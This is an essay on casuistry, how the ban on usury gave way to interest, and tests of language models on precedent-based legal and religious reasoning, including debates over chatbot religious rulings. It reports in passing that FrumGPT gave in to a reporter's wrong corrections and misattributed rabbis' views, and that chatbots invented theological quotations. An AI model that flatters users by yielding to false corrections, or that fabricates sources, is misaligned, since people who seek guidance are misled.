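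The cases are connected by maxims, short sayings such as "force may be repelled by force" that give the reason for the verdict in the paradigm case. Another maxim, that defence must be proportionate to the attack, weighs more heavily against using force as the threat gets smaller. A casuist can weigh several considerations, whereas a Muslim jurist using qiyas normally looks for the one feature that makes a ruling apply.

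Casuists also weighed authorities. They called an opinion "probable" if good arguments or respected authors supported it, which made it defensible but not necessarily more likely than not to be true. In 1577 the Spanish theologian Bartolomé de Medina argued that a person may act on a probable opinion even when the opposite opinion is more probable. This doctrine, probabilism, was the easiest part of casuistry for critics to attack.

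### Pascal's charge

Blaise Pascal attacked the Jesuit casuists in his *Provincial Letters* of 1656 and 1657. He argued that if one respected author can make an opinion probable, and people may act on any probable opinion, a confessor can excuse nearly anything by finding the right author. Pascal's fictional Jesuit gives examples. A gentleman who has been challenged to a duel may take a walk at the duelling ground and defend himself if his enemy attacks. Someone who needs cash may buy cloth on credit for, say, 110 crowns and immediately sell it back to the same merchant for 100, which leaves him with 100 crowns and a debt of 110 without anyone having made a loan.

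Jonsen and Toulmin reply that Pascal exposed bad casuistry, which good casuists had the means to reject. Some casuists had argued that a gentleman may kill a man who slaps him, because honour is worth as much as life. Others could answer that a slap is too unlike the paradigm case of a deadly attack. In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned both the argument about the slap and the contract for selling and reselling goods.

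This is a better defense of the method than of the people who used it, since the pope acted only after Pascal had made such examples notorious. A casuist cannot learn when to stop just from comparing cases, so he needs colleagues who know the same cases and are willing to object. Pascal's worry also applies to models that will write a respectable argument for whichever side the user names, as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did on abortion.

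### How the ban on usury gave way to interest

Medieval theologians used "usury" for any charge on a loan of money, however small. They relied on Luke 6:35, where Jesus tells his followers to lend and hope for nothing in return. Thomas Aquinas added that people use up money by spending it, as they use up wine by drinking it, so a lender who demands both repayment and a fee for using the money charges twice for the same thing. The clearest case was a rich man who lent to a hungry neighbour and demanded more back.

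John Noonan's *The Scholastic Analysis of Usury* (1957) traces the exceptions to the ban on usury, including one for a lender's losses. If a borrower repaid 1,000 florins late and the lender therefore had to pay a 40-florin penalty on a debt of his own, theologians let the lender claim the 40 florins because this only restored his earlier position. They called the compensation *interesse*, the source of the English word "interest".

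Forgone profit was a harder case. Suppose the lender would have spent the 1,000 florins on wool and made a profit of 80. Aquinas did not let him charge the 80, because he would be selling a profit he did not yet have and might never have made. Hostiensis, a canon lawyer of the same century, allowed the charge for a merchant who lent out of kindness and not as a business. By the sixteenth century many theologians accepted such claims, and an active merchant could nearly always make one.

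In 1605 the Jesuit Leonard Lessius went further and argued that a lender could charge the price that merchants on the Antwerp exchange put on doing without their money, even if he didn't point to a particular profit he had given up. In the 1830s Roman officials told confessors not to trouble people who charged the legal rate of interest. Under the Church's 1917 code of canon law, a loan still did not by itself justify any profit, but charging the legal rate was not wrong in itself.

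| Change | Reason | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders may recover a loss | Anyone who causes a loss should make it good | Extension |
| Lenders may recover a forgone profit | Missing a likely profit is also a loss | Extension, though it contradicts Aquinas |
| Merchants may charge the market price for doing without money | Merchants in general lose by lending | Revision |
| Anyone may charge the legal rate | Officials in the 1830s left the theory open | Revision, now official |

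The third row is the turning point because it shifts the burden of proof. Before, a charge was usury unless the individual lender could show a loss. Lessius argued that the market was already evidence of that loss, so the lender no longer had to show it himself. One could still call this an extension, since it relies on the same reason as the first two steps, but it removes the condition that had kept them exceptions.

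Defenders of continuity say that the rule stayed the same while the economy changed. When most people could only store their spare money, they gave up little by lending it, whereas in a commercial economy nearly every lender gives something up. This explains well why the exceptions spread, but a ban that permits almost every ordinary charge is hardly the ban of the medieval councils, which denied notorious usurers a Christian burial. Noonan stressed continuity in 1957, but in *A Church That Can and Cannot Change* (2005) he presented usury as an example of moral teaching that had changed.

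### Three-part arguments from precedents

Each step in this history depended on whether a difference between two loans mattered. The closest tests of whether models can make such judgments come from law, and several are from Kevin Ashley's group at the University of Pittsburgh. In *Employing LLMs and GenAI to Model Case-based Legal Argumentation*, Ashley (2026) describes how researchers have long broken cases down into factors, which are typical patterns of fact that strengthen or weaken one side's argument. His group uses a list of 26 factors from American trade secret law. These resemble the casuist's circumstances, except that experts have decided in advance which factors to list and which side each one favours.

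In *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to make three-part arguments from such lists. In one simplified example, the defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement that did not specify what was confidential.

1. The plaintiff cites a precedent that a plaintiff won, because the defendant in that case had also signed a nondisclosure agreement.
2. The defendant distinguishes that precedent, where the defendant had also bribed an employee. He then cites a case that a defendant won, because its agreement was also unspecific.
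3. The plaintiff distinguishes the second case, where the defendant had not signed a nondisclosure agreement.

The models received 30 invented sets of cases for the standard task. In another 30 sets, the current case shared no factors with either precedent, and the instructions told the models to stop instead of arguing. GPT-4.1 extracted the factors from each argument so that a program could compare them with the originals. In the table, "accuracy" is 100% minus the error rate, which is the number of factors a model wrongly attributed to a case divided by the total number of factors in the set.

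| Model | Accuracy (%) | Factors used (%) | Stopped when nothing was shared (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.6 | 85.2 | 86.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 97.0 | 54.0 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.0 | 42.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 96.5 | 69.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 96.4 | 77.5 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.4 | 64.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen QwQ 32B | 91.7 | 61.4 | 56.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 (70B distilled version) | 91.4 | 72.6 | 23.3 |

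The accuracy figures look better than they are. Each case had about 12 factors, so a set of three had about 36, and 91% accuracy means roughly three false attributions per argument. GPT-4o made about one false attribution in every eight arguments. The figures for factors used understate performance, because they count every factor in all three cases, including some that a good advocate may have no reason to mention.

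The failures to stop are more worrying. The DeepSeek model wrote in its reasoning that it should stop if the cases had nothing in common, then wrongly listed two factors as present in both. Pascal's criticisms of casuists would apply to this reasoning. GPT-4o failed in a different way, in one instance listing real facts that favoured the plaintiff but ignoring the lack of a comparable precedent.

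This test is rare in grading the comparison of cases as well as the verdict. It checks whether the comparisons are factually correct, but not whether they are persuasive.

### Finding the differences that matter

Suppose a plaintiff relies on a precedent in which the winner had locked up its designs, but this plaintiff left its own unlocked. The defendant will point out the difference. If the plaintiff made the defendant sign a nondisclosure agreement, it can reply that it also took steps to protect its secret. The difference matters much more if the plaintiff took no precautions.

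*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a formal test. A difference is significant if one side can emphasise it and the other cannot downplay it by pointing to another fact that serves the same purpose. The researchers gave six models pairs of invented cases with four factors each, along with a diagram linking the factors to broader concerns, such as efforts to keep the information secret. A program calculated the correct answers to the 253 questions in each of the three tasks.

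All six models listed the differences between the cases perfectly. When they had to say whether a given difference could be emphasised or downplayed, GPT-5 was right 92% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 65%. The third task was to find every significant difference, and the best model, a version of Qwen3 that reasons before answering, did so only 34% of the time. A version without that reasoning scored 30% on the second task and zero on the third.

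An answer to the last task counted only if the whole list was right, which accounts for some of the drop. If a pair of cases has four differences and a model judges each correctly 92% of the time, it should get the complete list right about

0.92⁴ ≈ 72%

of the time, assuming that its errors are independent. GPT-5 did no better than 34%, so it must also have had trouble putting the steps together. An excerpt from GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning shows how this can happen. The model overlooked one link in the diagram and so treated a difference as significant when the other side had an answer to it.

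The models also wrote more when they were wrong. On the second task, GPT-5 used an average of 4,456 tokens of reasoning for wrong answers and 3,081 for right ones. The researchers suggest that models overthink difficult problems. But harder questions may simply take more reasoning and be answered wrongly more often.

Newer models may do much better on a task this mechanical, but it still wouldn't test what a reformer most needs, the ability to argue for a new link between a fact and a concern. The diagram fixes which facts support which concerns, so a model that proposed a new link would lose marks. Lessius was in effect arguing for such a link, from the market price of money to a lender's loss.

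### Concepts or vocabulary

A model might cite the right factor because it recognises the legal idea, or because it recognises words that usually accompany that idea. Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, looked for the 26 factors in the internal activity of three small open models as they read short invented passages. A simple classifier trained on this activity could separate passages containing each factor from other passages almost perfectly, but so could a classifier that saw only the words and word pairs in the text. The result can't show that the models represent anything beyond vocabulary.

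The researchers also searched for single internal features that track each factor. Two similar factors among the 26 are that a rival *could* have discovered the information by taking the product apart and that the defendant *did*. In Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, the best feature for each has the same identification number. Such a feature probably tracks the subject of reverse engineering rather than the legal difference. It can still score about 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect, because passages about the other factor make up only a small part of the comparison. Casuistry consists largely of distinctions like this one, though the model may use other features to make it.

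### Leaving the comparison to a program

Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases*, used a language model to select relevant earlier cases from their descriptions, then a program to work out the result. The cases were invented credit-card applications with up to ten factors, five in the applicant's favour and five against.

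The program starts from a default answer, such as rejection. An earlier case with the opposite outcome overrides the default if the new applicant has every factor in that case, and a more detailed earlier case can override that one. In the researchers' example, a bank rejected someone with a limited credit history. It approved someone else who had a limited history and a low income but had been in steady work for years. A new applicant has a limited history and good relations with the bank. The approval does not cover her because she lacks the other two factors, low income and steady work, so the program rejects her.

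Under this theory, the program rejects an applicant who has a limited history and years of steady work but not the low income of the person the bank approved. She looks better than that person, but the approved case includes a factor she lacks, and the theory doesn't account for whether a factor helps or hurts. A rabbi would reach the opposite result at once with a kal va-homer.

The researchers compared this system with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, each working alone from a single prompt. The table gives GPT-4o's results without special instructions, with rejection as the default, and with approval as the default.

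| Factors in the new case | GPT-4o alone (%) | GPT-4o with the program (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 54 / 60 | 24 / 46 |
| 8 | 46 / 62 | 74 / 66 |
| 10 | 18 / 80 | 98 / 96 |

Fungwacharakorn and colleagues conclude that combining models with symbolic reasoning is crucial when cases have many factors. The evidence for this is weaker than the last row suggests. Every earlier case covers an applicant with all ten factors, so the model can hardly go wrong about which are relevant. With six factors, where the model has to work out which cases are relevant, the combined system did worse than a coin toss.

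The correct answer was also whatever the theory implied. The researchers complain that the models working alone sometimes counted the points for and against an applicant, even when told not to. This broke the rules of the test, but a bank manager might think it more sensible than following them. The earlier outcomes also appear to have been random, except for applications with only good or only bad factors. A casuist studies settled cases to learn why people decided them as they did, which random outcomes can't show.

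### Case repositories

In an earlier project, *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed guiding the behaviour of AI systems with a collection of difficult user questions and judgments about how a model should respond. They cite casuistry as a forerunner, and their method resembles it at first. They gathered 33 requests for legal advice, many from Reddit, and held workshops in which 20 legal experts identified the circumstances that affected what a suitable answer would be. For a question about a mobile game company, these included where the company operated and whether children played its games. The researchers then used GPT-4 to vary the circumstances and produce new cases.

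The resemblance weakens when it comes to authority. Under the proposal, members of the public would rate how appropriate or harmful each kind of response is, from a refusal to specific advice. A casuist weighs an author's reasons as well as his reputation, but these ratings come without reasons, so a model has no maxim to apply to the next case. The raters would also be judging how a chatbot should handle a question, not what the answer is.

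The same team continued working with the experts in *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But* (Cheong, Xia and colleagues, 2024), which presented the method as a way to turn professional knowledge into policies for models. This is a reasonable use of cases, but people do the casuistry and the models only follow the results.

### The Warsaw test of chatbots as theologians

Casuistry developed within Catholic theology, and Marcin Trepczyński, a philosopher at the University of Warsaw, has tested chatbots on Christian theological material. In *Testing AI as a Rational Theologian* (2024), he gave ChatGPT, mainly running GPT-4o, and Gemini 1.5 nine groups of tasks, including interpreting the Bible, finding faults in theological arguments, constructing such arguments and giving guidance. He set criteria for demonstrating each skill and treated more complex or independent work as more advanced.

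ChatGPT scored 86% overall and Gemini 84%. Trepczyński concludes that both have the core skills of a rational theologian, by which he means someone who uses logic and philosophical concepts to discuss religious questions. But he found that they made mistakes in their own inferences and in judging other people's, and that they invented quotations from theological sources. Errors of logic seem too important in a test of rationality to be averaged into an overall score.

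Two of the nine groups also cover tasks that theologians are not usually asked to do. In one, the chatbots devised their own criteria for a rational theologian, and in the other they evaluated the theological skills of language models. A chatbot can do well on both without knowing much theology. The assessments appear under Trepczyński's name alone, but he published the full conversations, so other theologians can check his assessments.

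The two chatbots disagreed on a practical question they were asked to answer within the Hanafi school of Islamic law. A casuist would want to know whether they disagreed about the rule, the facts or the closest earlier case. None of the nine groups is devoted to comparing moral cases, although theologians depend on such comparisons in their most practical job, advising someone who faces a hard choice.

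People can grade a model's reasoning about cases, though it is expensive. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three senior law students, trained in the case law of the European Court of Human Rights and supervised by an expert, rated GPT-5.4's reasoning in 22 of the court's cases. They all rated the same answers, so the researchers could measure how far the students agreed with one another and with model judges. But the students rated the reasoning's overall quality, which can't show whether a model chose the wrong precedent or chose the right one and missed an important difference between it and the case at hand.

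## Religious chatbots and the authority to rule

Trepczyński put theological questions to general-purpose chatbots. Some developers have built chatbots for members of a single tradition, who may act on the answers. The texts and instructions that developers give such a chatbot largely determine whether it could ever offer its users a new argument.

### FrumGPT on women rabbis

In 2023 Eli Hochberg, a marketing consultant in Baltimore, offered FrumGPT, a chatbot for strictly Orthodox Jews ("frum" means observant). It worked by text message, so people who avoid the internet for religious reasons could use it. Hochberg said he and a partner had started from ChatGPT and added rabbinic texts representing a "wide range" of viewpoints.

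The Forward's *Does the Orthodox ChatGPT think women can be rabbis?* describes several days of questioning FrumGPT. The chatbot answered that it was "not appropriate" for a woman to serve as a rabbi, and cited "many gedolei Torah", or leading authorities. The Orthodox Union, a large American organisation of synagogues, has taken the same position, but women were serving as clergy in several of its synagogues. The quoted answer doesn't mention these women.

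FrumGPT did report disagreement on other questions, sometimes wrongly. It correctly answered that Orthodox Jews disagree about whether women may teach Torah to men. It also answered that authorities disagreed about the safety of coronavirus vaccines, and listed three rabbis as sceptics. But one had told people to ask their doctors, another had encouraged vaccination, and the third had died in 1995, before the vaccines existed. A user couldn't tell from these answers where the tradition was really divided.

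When the reporter asked whose writings it consulted, FrumGPT listed about a dozen strictly Orthodox leaders of the twentieth and twenty-first centuries. A model's account of its own sources is unreliable, but this list is consistent with FrumGPT's answers.

The reporter asked FrumGPT only for its own position, so we don't know whether it could have argued the opposing case, for women rabbis. Such an argument could start from *Is an AI Posek Kosher?* by Gil Student, a rabbi who works for the Orthodox Union. He writes that a qualified woman may decide questions of Jewish law, which he distinguishes from serving as a rabbi. A reformer could ask which of a rabbi's other duties such a woman is unable to perform.

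Hochberg told the Forward that anyone who uses a chatbot to decide a question of Jewish law "needs to talk to a rabbi anyways". That advice is sensible but doesn't help a user who never learns that rabbis disagree. FrumGPT also accepted the reporter's corrections when they were wrong, so it might have agreed with a user who insisted that women may be rabbis without offering an argument.

### Quotations or answers

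Student also works on the Orthodox Union's own chatbot, which draws on a huge archive of recorded lectures. On a panel that the Jewish podcast 18Forty published, he said that he had wanted it only to quote the lectures, but the feedback was that nobody wanted this. He gave the example of a hiker who sees the sun setting and just wants to know whether he can still say the afternoon prayer. The rabbis who used Dicta's system had asked for sources instead, but rabbis know how to get from sources to a ruling.

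Zach Fish, whose company Sofer.ai makes transcription software for Jewish organisations, described a compromise in which a model finds the most relevant passage and ordinary code copies it from the original, including any mistakes in the text. This prevents invented quotations, but a chatbot that shows only the quotations can't offer an argument that nobody has made before.

Student wants chatbots to give "mainstream" answers, so that people who follow those answers feel at home in their communities. Rabbi Aryeh Klapper, dean of the Center for Modern Torah Leadership, wanted such answers to add that some people do otherwise. Student replied that developers could program this very easily. If Student is right, when a chatbot leaves out dissent, its developers either chose that or didn't think about it.

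Omran, Hassan and Hassan (2026), in *Artificial Reasoning and Islamic Law*, discuss a fatwa system called Aftina. Before answering, it searches authoritative sources such as the archives of Dar al-Ifta, a state fatwa office. This makes its answers more stable and less prone to invention. But Omran and colleagues warn that such systems can favour websites that are merely prominent, such as IslamWeb.

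Search can also miss the texts a reformer needs, because it retrieves passages that resemble the question. Egypt's reformers solved a problem about inheritance with a verse about bequests. A search for rulings on a grandchild's inheritance would probably return many statements of the rule that excludes the grandchild, and might not return that verse.

A general-purpose model may refuse to give a ruling but still produce arguments. GPT-5 told Brand that it could not give a ruling even if it had all the details, because a ruling needs a rabbi who knows the person and can take responsibility. It offered to summarise the sources, set out the main opinions and draft a brief for his rabbi. It also produced a new argument about virtual places when he asked for one.

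### Abraham's case for machine rulings

Michael Abraham, the Israeli rabbi who helped turn the kal va-homer into an algorithm, sees no reason in principle why a machine should not issue religious rulings. In *On Technological Phobias and AI Rulings*, which he wrote soon after ChatGPT appeared, he distinguishes formal authority from expertise. People had to obey the Sanhedrin, the ancient high court, because it had formal authority, but they rely on today's decisors only because their expertise makes them probably right. Abraham would extend the same trust to a machine that was right as often. A community's rabbi does have formal authority, but it comes from the community's agreement rather than his expertise, and Abraham remarks that the community could equally have appointed a cattle herder.

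Abraham was partly answering Yaakov Ariel, an Israeli rabbi who had said that only human thought can decide Jewish law. Ariel cited another rabbi's opinion that it is better to have a Torah scroll checked by a person who made a mistake than by a computer that didn't. Abraham calls this absurd. He suggests that if the worry is about mistakes, a machine could decide various cases and human decisors could evaluate the results.

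Evaluating them would be harder than he implies. Tzohar's *Artificial Intelligence can Imitate Rabbinic Rulings*, from an organisation of Israeli Orthodox rabbis, asks how anyone could call a machine's ruling correct when rabbis so often disagree. Abraham's partial answer is that the arguments for a ruling can be right or wrong even when several conclusions are legitimate. But he expected this reasoning to be the hard part for machines. He thought machines would find precedents and apply principles fairly well but struggle for some time with creative analogies.

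He illustrates the difference with a primitive random text generator, which could produce convincing passages in the style of Rav Kook, a mystical thinker, but which he thought would have had no chance of composing the close legal analysis of Akiva Eiger, a celebrated Talmudist. In a later column, *Man and Machine—May the Lord Save*, he reports that Dicta has trained an automatic posek and calls its results "quite impressive", praising its rabbinic Aramaic. Writing good Aramaic is closer to imitating Kook's style than to reasoning like Eiger, and he gives no examples of the system's rulings.

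### Responsibility for a ruling

Klapper's main objection to machine rulings is that every human action needs "a human address for responsibility". He gives an example from biblical law, which requires a person who commits certain sins by mistake to bring an offering. A machine would not bring the offering if its ruling caused the mistake.

The Conservative movement, a non-Orthodox branch of Judaism, reached a similar view before ChatGPT existed. In June 2019, its law committee voted 18 to 0 to approve a responsum, or formal legal opinion, by Nevins (2019), *AI, Autonomous Machines & Halakhah*. According to his summary, *Artificial Intelligence*, machines may help people make and carry out momentous decisions, but a human must remain responsible, especially in matters of life and death. Nevins drew on the law of agency and damages, which suits self-driving cars better than legal advice. Scribe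 Quarterly (2025) extends his conclusion to chatbots that interpret Jewish law, arguing that rabbis must help train them and that a person must be responsible for the advice they give.

One reply is that the responsibility never has to pass to the machine. Klapper himself holds that it belongs first to the person who acts, and that asking a rabbi transfers only part of it. He asks candidates for conversion what they would do if their rabbi told them to commit genocide, and the right answer is that they would disobey. On this view, someone who consults a chatbot remains responsible, just as he would after consulting a book.

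Klapper accepts this but fears that users will think the machine has decided for them. He also objects that a person who takes every answer from a system they can't inspect is not living a religious life, even if all the answers are correct. He suggests that a chatbot show what else follows from each legitimate answer, for example by listing the rulings it would imply on nine other questions. The user would then choose between two patterns of ten rulings. This would at least show users that there is a disagreement and make them think about the reasons behind it.

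### Membership of the covenant

Student argues that only a member of the Jewish covenant can issue a new ruling. He knows of no text that bars even a learned gentile from doing so, and builds his case from other rules:

1. The Talmud forbids a student to rule in his teacher's presence. Meir of Rothenburg, a thirteenth-century German authority, let the student report a ruling he had found in a book. Reporting a ruling is therefore different from issuing one.
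2. When one rabbi has forbidden something, another may not permit it. On one explanation, the first ruling did more than describe the law, because it gave the object a religious status.
3. Isaac of Corbeil, a French authority of the same century, counted issuing rulings as a commandment.
4. Only people within the covenant can perform this religious act, so neither a gentile nor a machine can.

Student's argument is a good example of extension because it applies rules about students and rabbis to a case they don't mention. He is less convinced by the argument that God guides rabbis but not machines. He asks why God couldn't give this guidance through a machine if it is for the questioner's sake.

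The fourth step is the weakest. On the panel, Student said that the person ruling must belong to the same religious fellowship as the person asking. Klapper pointed out that gentiles ask rabbis about the seven laws that Judaism considers binding on all humanity. Student could instead require only that the person ruling be Jewish, but the first three steps don't establish this. Abraham rejects the idea that a ruling is a special act. When a reader asked whether a gentile's ruling would be valid, he replied, "There is no such thing as a valid ruling", and said there are only people who know and people who don't.

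Another reply is to accept Student's requirement and look for a person who can meet it. Jews must make the matzah for the first night of Passover with the commandment in mind. Nineteenth-century rabbis argued bitterly about matzah-making machines, partly because a machine has no intentions. Some who permitted them held that the person operating the machine could supply the intention. Someone who runs a model and issues its answer might supply the religious act in the same way. But the operator of a matzah machine knows in advance that it will produce matzah, while a model's answer could be right or wrong. To stand behind the answer, the person issuing it would have to understand it and agree with it, and would then be the one ruling.

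### Ijtihad and the ranks of jurists

The Islamic version of this objection is that ijtihad is human effort by definition. A classical definition describes a jurist who exerts himself until he feels he can do no more, and a model presumably has no such feeling. In a well-known hadith, a judge who strives and reaches the right answer gets two rewards, and one who strives and errs gets one. This supports the objection, because the effort has religious value even when the answer is wrong. But in the hadith, being right is separate from having tried, so the definition can't show that a machine's conclusion is wrong.

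Omran and colleagues compare language models with the traditional ranks of jurists. A mujtahid is qualified to perform ijtihad, a mufti answers people's questions with fatwas, and a muqallid follows others' rulings.

| Rank | Work | Verdict on models |
|---|---|---|
| Theorist | Analyses and classifies the law | Partial simulation |
| Mufti | Answers a question in light of the circumstances | Inadequate |
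| Restricted mujtahid, or jurist who weighs opinions | Identifies the stronger opinion within a school | Unsatisfactory |
| Muqallid | Follows established rulings | Models recall far more, but are not independent |

They ran no tests of their own, and the published evidence is less clear than these verdicts suggest. They cite *IslamicLegalBench* as evidence that models are weak at identifying the 'illah, but the strongest models did well on that task. They also write that models can't distinguish definitive from probable evidence unless a text or prompt makes the distinction explicit. This would be a serious defect in a reformer, but they cite no experiment that measured it.

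The table also leaves out the work that matters most for reform. Omran and colleagues describe an older scheme of six ranks in which the restricted mujtahid extends his school's reasoning to questions the school has not addressed. Their verdict on this rank covers only the weighing of existing opinions. The table omits the independent mujtahid, who can establish a school's method.

Their more basic objection is that models reproduce patterns of reasoning statistically and so do not reason as jurists do. If that alone disqualifies models, no test result could raise a model's rank. The objection may be a good reason to deny a model the title of jurist, but a reader still has to examine the model's argument.

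### A ruling for the person who asks

Yuval Cherlow, an Israeli rabbi who heads Tzohar's ethics centre, argued in a lecture that a rabbi deciding questions of Jewish law should rule differently for different people, which an algorithm may be unable to do. His example, as Abraham reports it, was Moshe Feinstein, who allowed a guide dog into a synagogue. Cherlow thinks Feinstein first saw that he had to permit it for human reasons and only then looked for legal arguments. Raskin, in *AI Paskening Halacha*, says that a rabbi must know the sources, the details of the question, and how to apply the law to the questioner's circumstances and level of observance. He thinks a machine can help collect information but is limited in judging the person.

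Muslim jurists have made the same demand. Al-Qarafi told muftis to find out the custom in a foreign questioner's home region and follow it, even when it went against the rulings in their books. Omran and colleagues treat this requirement as an argument against models, since users often don't know which circumstances to mention. But al-Qarafi expected the mufti to find out, and developers can make a chatbot ask questions too.

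Abraham at first dismissed Cherlow's point. He thinks a decisor should lay out the legitimate options and the "price" of each, and let the questioner choose. In the later column he concedes that even listing the options requires understanding the questioner's situation, and that a decisor may be too far from it to rule.

Abraham's main example is the Kovno ghetto in Lithuania during the Holocaust. A rabbi in the ghetto held that property law no longer applied there, so there was no such thing as theft. A later scholar criticised this, and Abraham replied that someone who had not lived there could not judge. He asks readers to imagine two people in a falling lift, one of whom refuses to lend the other a pen for a last letter to his family. Taking the pen by force would normally be robbery, but it is hard to be sure ownership still means anything in that lift.

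Abraham gives a more ordinary example about the role of women in a modern synagogue. The congregation's young rabbi consults his old teacher, who lives in a much more conservative world. Abraham thinks the teacher can advise, but the young rabbi must decide, because only he knows what the practices mean to the people involved.

Abraham thinks none of this rules out a machine decisor. He argues that a decisor has to understand a person's distress but does not have to feel it, and that a machine could learn to take distress into account from recordings of consultations and the rulings that followed. He proposes giving a machine everything a decisor sees and hears. If it still ruled differently, he suggests, human empathy might involve something beyond the senses. But the difference could just as easily mean that the machine had too few examples, or that the decisors disagreed among themselves.

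Learning from past rulings works best when decisors have already ruled for people in much the same position. No earlier rulings addressed conditions like those in the Kovno ghetto. On women's roles, a model trained mostly on older rabbis' rulings could reproduce their distance from women's lives along with their learning.

Tzohar's article concedes that models may learn to imitate the emotional side of rulings. The main hope it expresses is that religious people will still want a bond with the person who answers them, as the Israelites came to Moses "to seek God". Abraham replies that anyone who wants this bond can go to a rabbi, and that their wish is no reason to forbid a machine to answer everyone else.

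### When a scholar adopts the argument

The soundness of an argument drafted by a machine doesn't depend on whether anyone must follow the machine's decisions. Abraham and GPT-5, for example, made similar arguments. Some Jewish prayers require a quorum of ten, and under the accepted rules the ten must be together in one place. Abraham argues that ten people on a Zoom call qualify because the call is a place for them. GPT-5's argument to Brand about virtual rooms relied on much the same idea. The accepted rules count equally against both arguments, and Abraham's standing as a rabbi doesn't make his any sounder.

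If a qualified scholar examines a model's argument, finds it convincing and issues a ruling based on it, the scholar is responsible for the ruling. A rabbi belongs to the covenant, and Student explicitly allows an AI to propose approaches for a rabbi to evaluate. In Islamic law, a jurist's effort could go into testing the argument against the evidence. The objections about responsibility, the covenant and human effort are still reasons to deny a machine the final decision, but not to reject an argument that a scholar has checked.

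However, people have to actually check the model's rulings. Klapper proposes using a model to help with financial law, where American rabbinical courts have few precedents and the parties can't predict the result. The model would write a thousand imaginary cases with possible rulings. The Beth Din of America would then say which rulings it agreed with, perhaps 750 of them, and lawyers could treat those as precedents. But Klapper fears that in thirty years Jewish law could consist of precedents that nobody understands, so he wants human decisors to oversee the process.

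A court with a thousand cases to read might look mainly at the results. GPT-4's first answer to Broyde reached the same conclusion he did, but by slightly faulty reasoning. A court that checked only whether it agreed with the conclusion would have approved the answer. The faulty reasoning would then have become a precedent for other cases, where it might give the wrong result.

Cherlow's objection is harder to answer this way, because some arguments depend on facts about how people live. In his argument about Zoom, Abraham assumes that the people on a call are together in a meaningful sense. A reader of his column replied that most social life went back to meeting in person after the pandemic because people don't feel together on Zoom. A model can state Abraham's premise, but someone who knows the people concerned has to judge whether it is true.

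Arguments for reform often rest on factual premises about a community. Hillel's case for the prosbul began with the observation that people had stopped lending. A learned scholar who lives far from the community may be no more able than a model to confirm such a fact, so his approval would not be enough.

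## How an argument for reform could be tested

To test whether models can regularly produce good arguments for reform, researchers would need to have scholars judge many of them under controlled conditions. Nobody appears to have done this for a religious or legal tradition. But researchers have run large tests of this kind on model-written ideas for scientific research, and a test of reform arguments could copy much of their design.

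### Questions and sources

The questions must have no published answer, or a model could pass by paraphrasing one. Keeping the test items private, as *IslamicLegalBench* did with most of its own, doesn't solve this if the answers come from books in the training data. A better source is disputes that a court or committee first decided after the model's training ended. Scholars will have written arguments about these disputes, which testers can compare with the model's.

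New technology raises such questions every year for tests of extension, but they are harder to find for tests of revision, because most reformers have already published their arguments. Testers could look for rulings that have only recently begun to cause problems, or ask scholars for arguments they have not yet published.

The model must also find its own sources, because choosing them is a large part of the work, and Broyde did that for GPT-4. A model that can search the whole web might find the decision itself, so testers could give it a fixed library of the tradition's texts that ends the day before the decision, and give human scholars the same library.

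The wording of a question can also reveal the answer. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models for hypotheses about problems taken from recent scientific papers. They discarded background material if any sentence in it closely resembled the paper's hypothesis. A legal test should likewise ask "What can the law do for this grandchild?" rather than "Does a grandfather owe a bequest to a grandchild who cannot inherit?", which already contains most of Egypt's argument.

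Testers should also ask for the best case against the reform, in a separate conversation. If the model argues much better for one side, it may favour that side, or that side may have better arguments. Comparing each brief with one a human wrote for the same side would help distinguish these explanations. GPT-4's case against the priest's blessing, for instance, left out the strict arguments that Broyde had collected.

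### Blind grading by scholars

The graders should belong to a named school of interpretation, because schools differ over which arguments are valid. They should not know who wrote each argument, and about half the arguments should come from human scholars. A grader who knows that a machine wrote everything may be harsher than usual or more easily impressed. The human arguments also provide a baseline, without which a mark of six out of ten would be hard to interpret.

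Model judges would be cheaper than human judges, but they are poor substitutes. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), two human experts compared 50 samples of research questions for obviousness and agreed 60% of the time. Agreement between a human and a model fell as low as 22%. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* reports that when GPT-4o overmarked the Polish legal exam papers, it did so mainly on law and logic, not style.

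*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) is the best precedent for blind grading. Si, Yang and Hashimoto paid 49 researchers who work on language technology to write one research idea each, and used a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write ideas on the same topics. A language model then rewrote all the ideas in one style, and one of the three checked that the human ideas had kept their content. In a small trial, experts who tried to tell the rewritten human ideas from the system's were right only half the time.

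Seventy-nine experts then wrote 298 blind reviews. On a ten-point scale, they gave the model's ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. They rated the model's ideas slightly less feasible, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The comparison was a little unfair to the humans. The system generated 4,000 rough ideas on each topic and kept the ones it ranked highest, while 37 of the 49 researchers thought of theirs on the spot. On average, they ranked these ideas only in the top 43% of their past ideas. In a test of reform arguments, human scholars should have as much time as they would spend on a real ruling. They should also check the rewritten versions themselves, because in law a small change in wording can change the argument.

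A single overall mark would hide too much. An argument can have accurate sources and a bad inference, or it can be flawless and two hundred years old. Graders could answer these questions separately:

| Part | Question for the grader |
|---|---|
| Premises | Does the school accept each source, and does the source support what the argument takes from it? |
| Steps | Does the school's method allow each inference? |
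| Novelty | Has anyone published this argument before, and where? |
| Force | Would a scholar of this school have to answer it? |
| Agreement | Do you accept the conclusion? |

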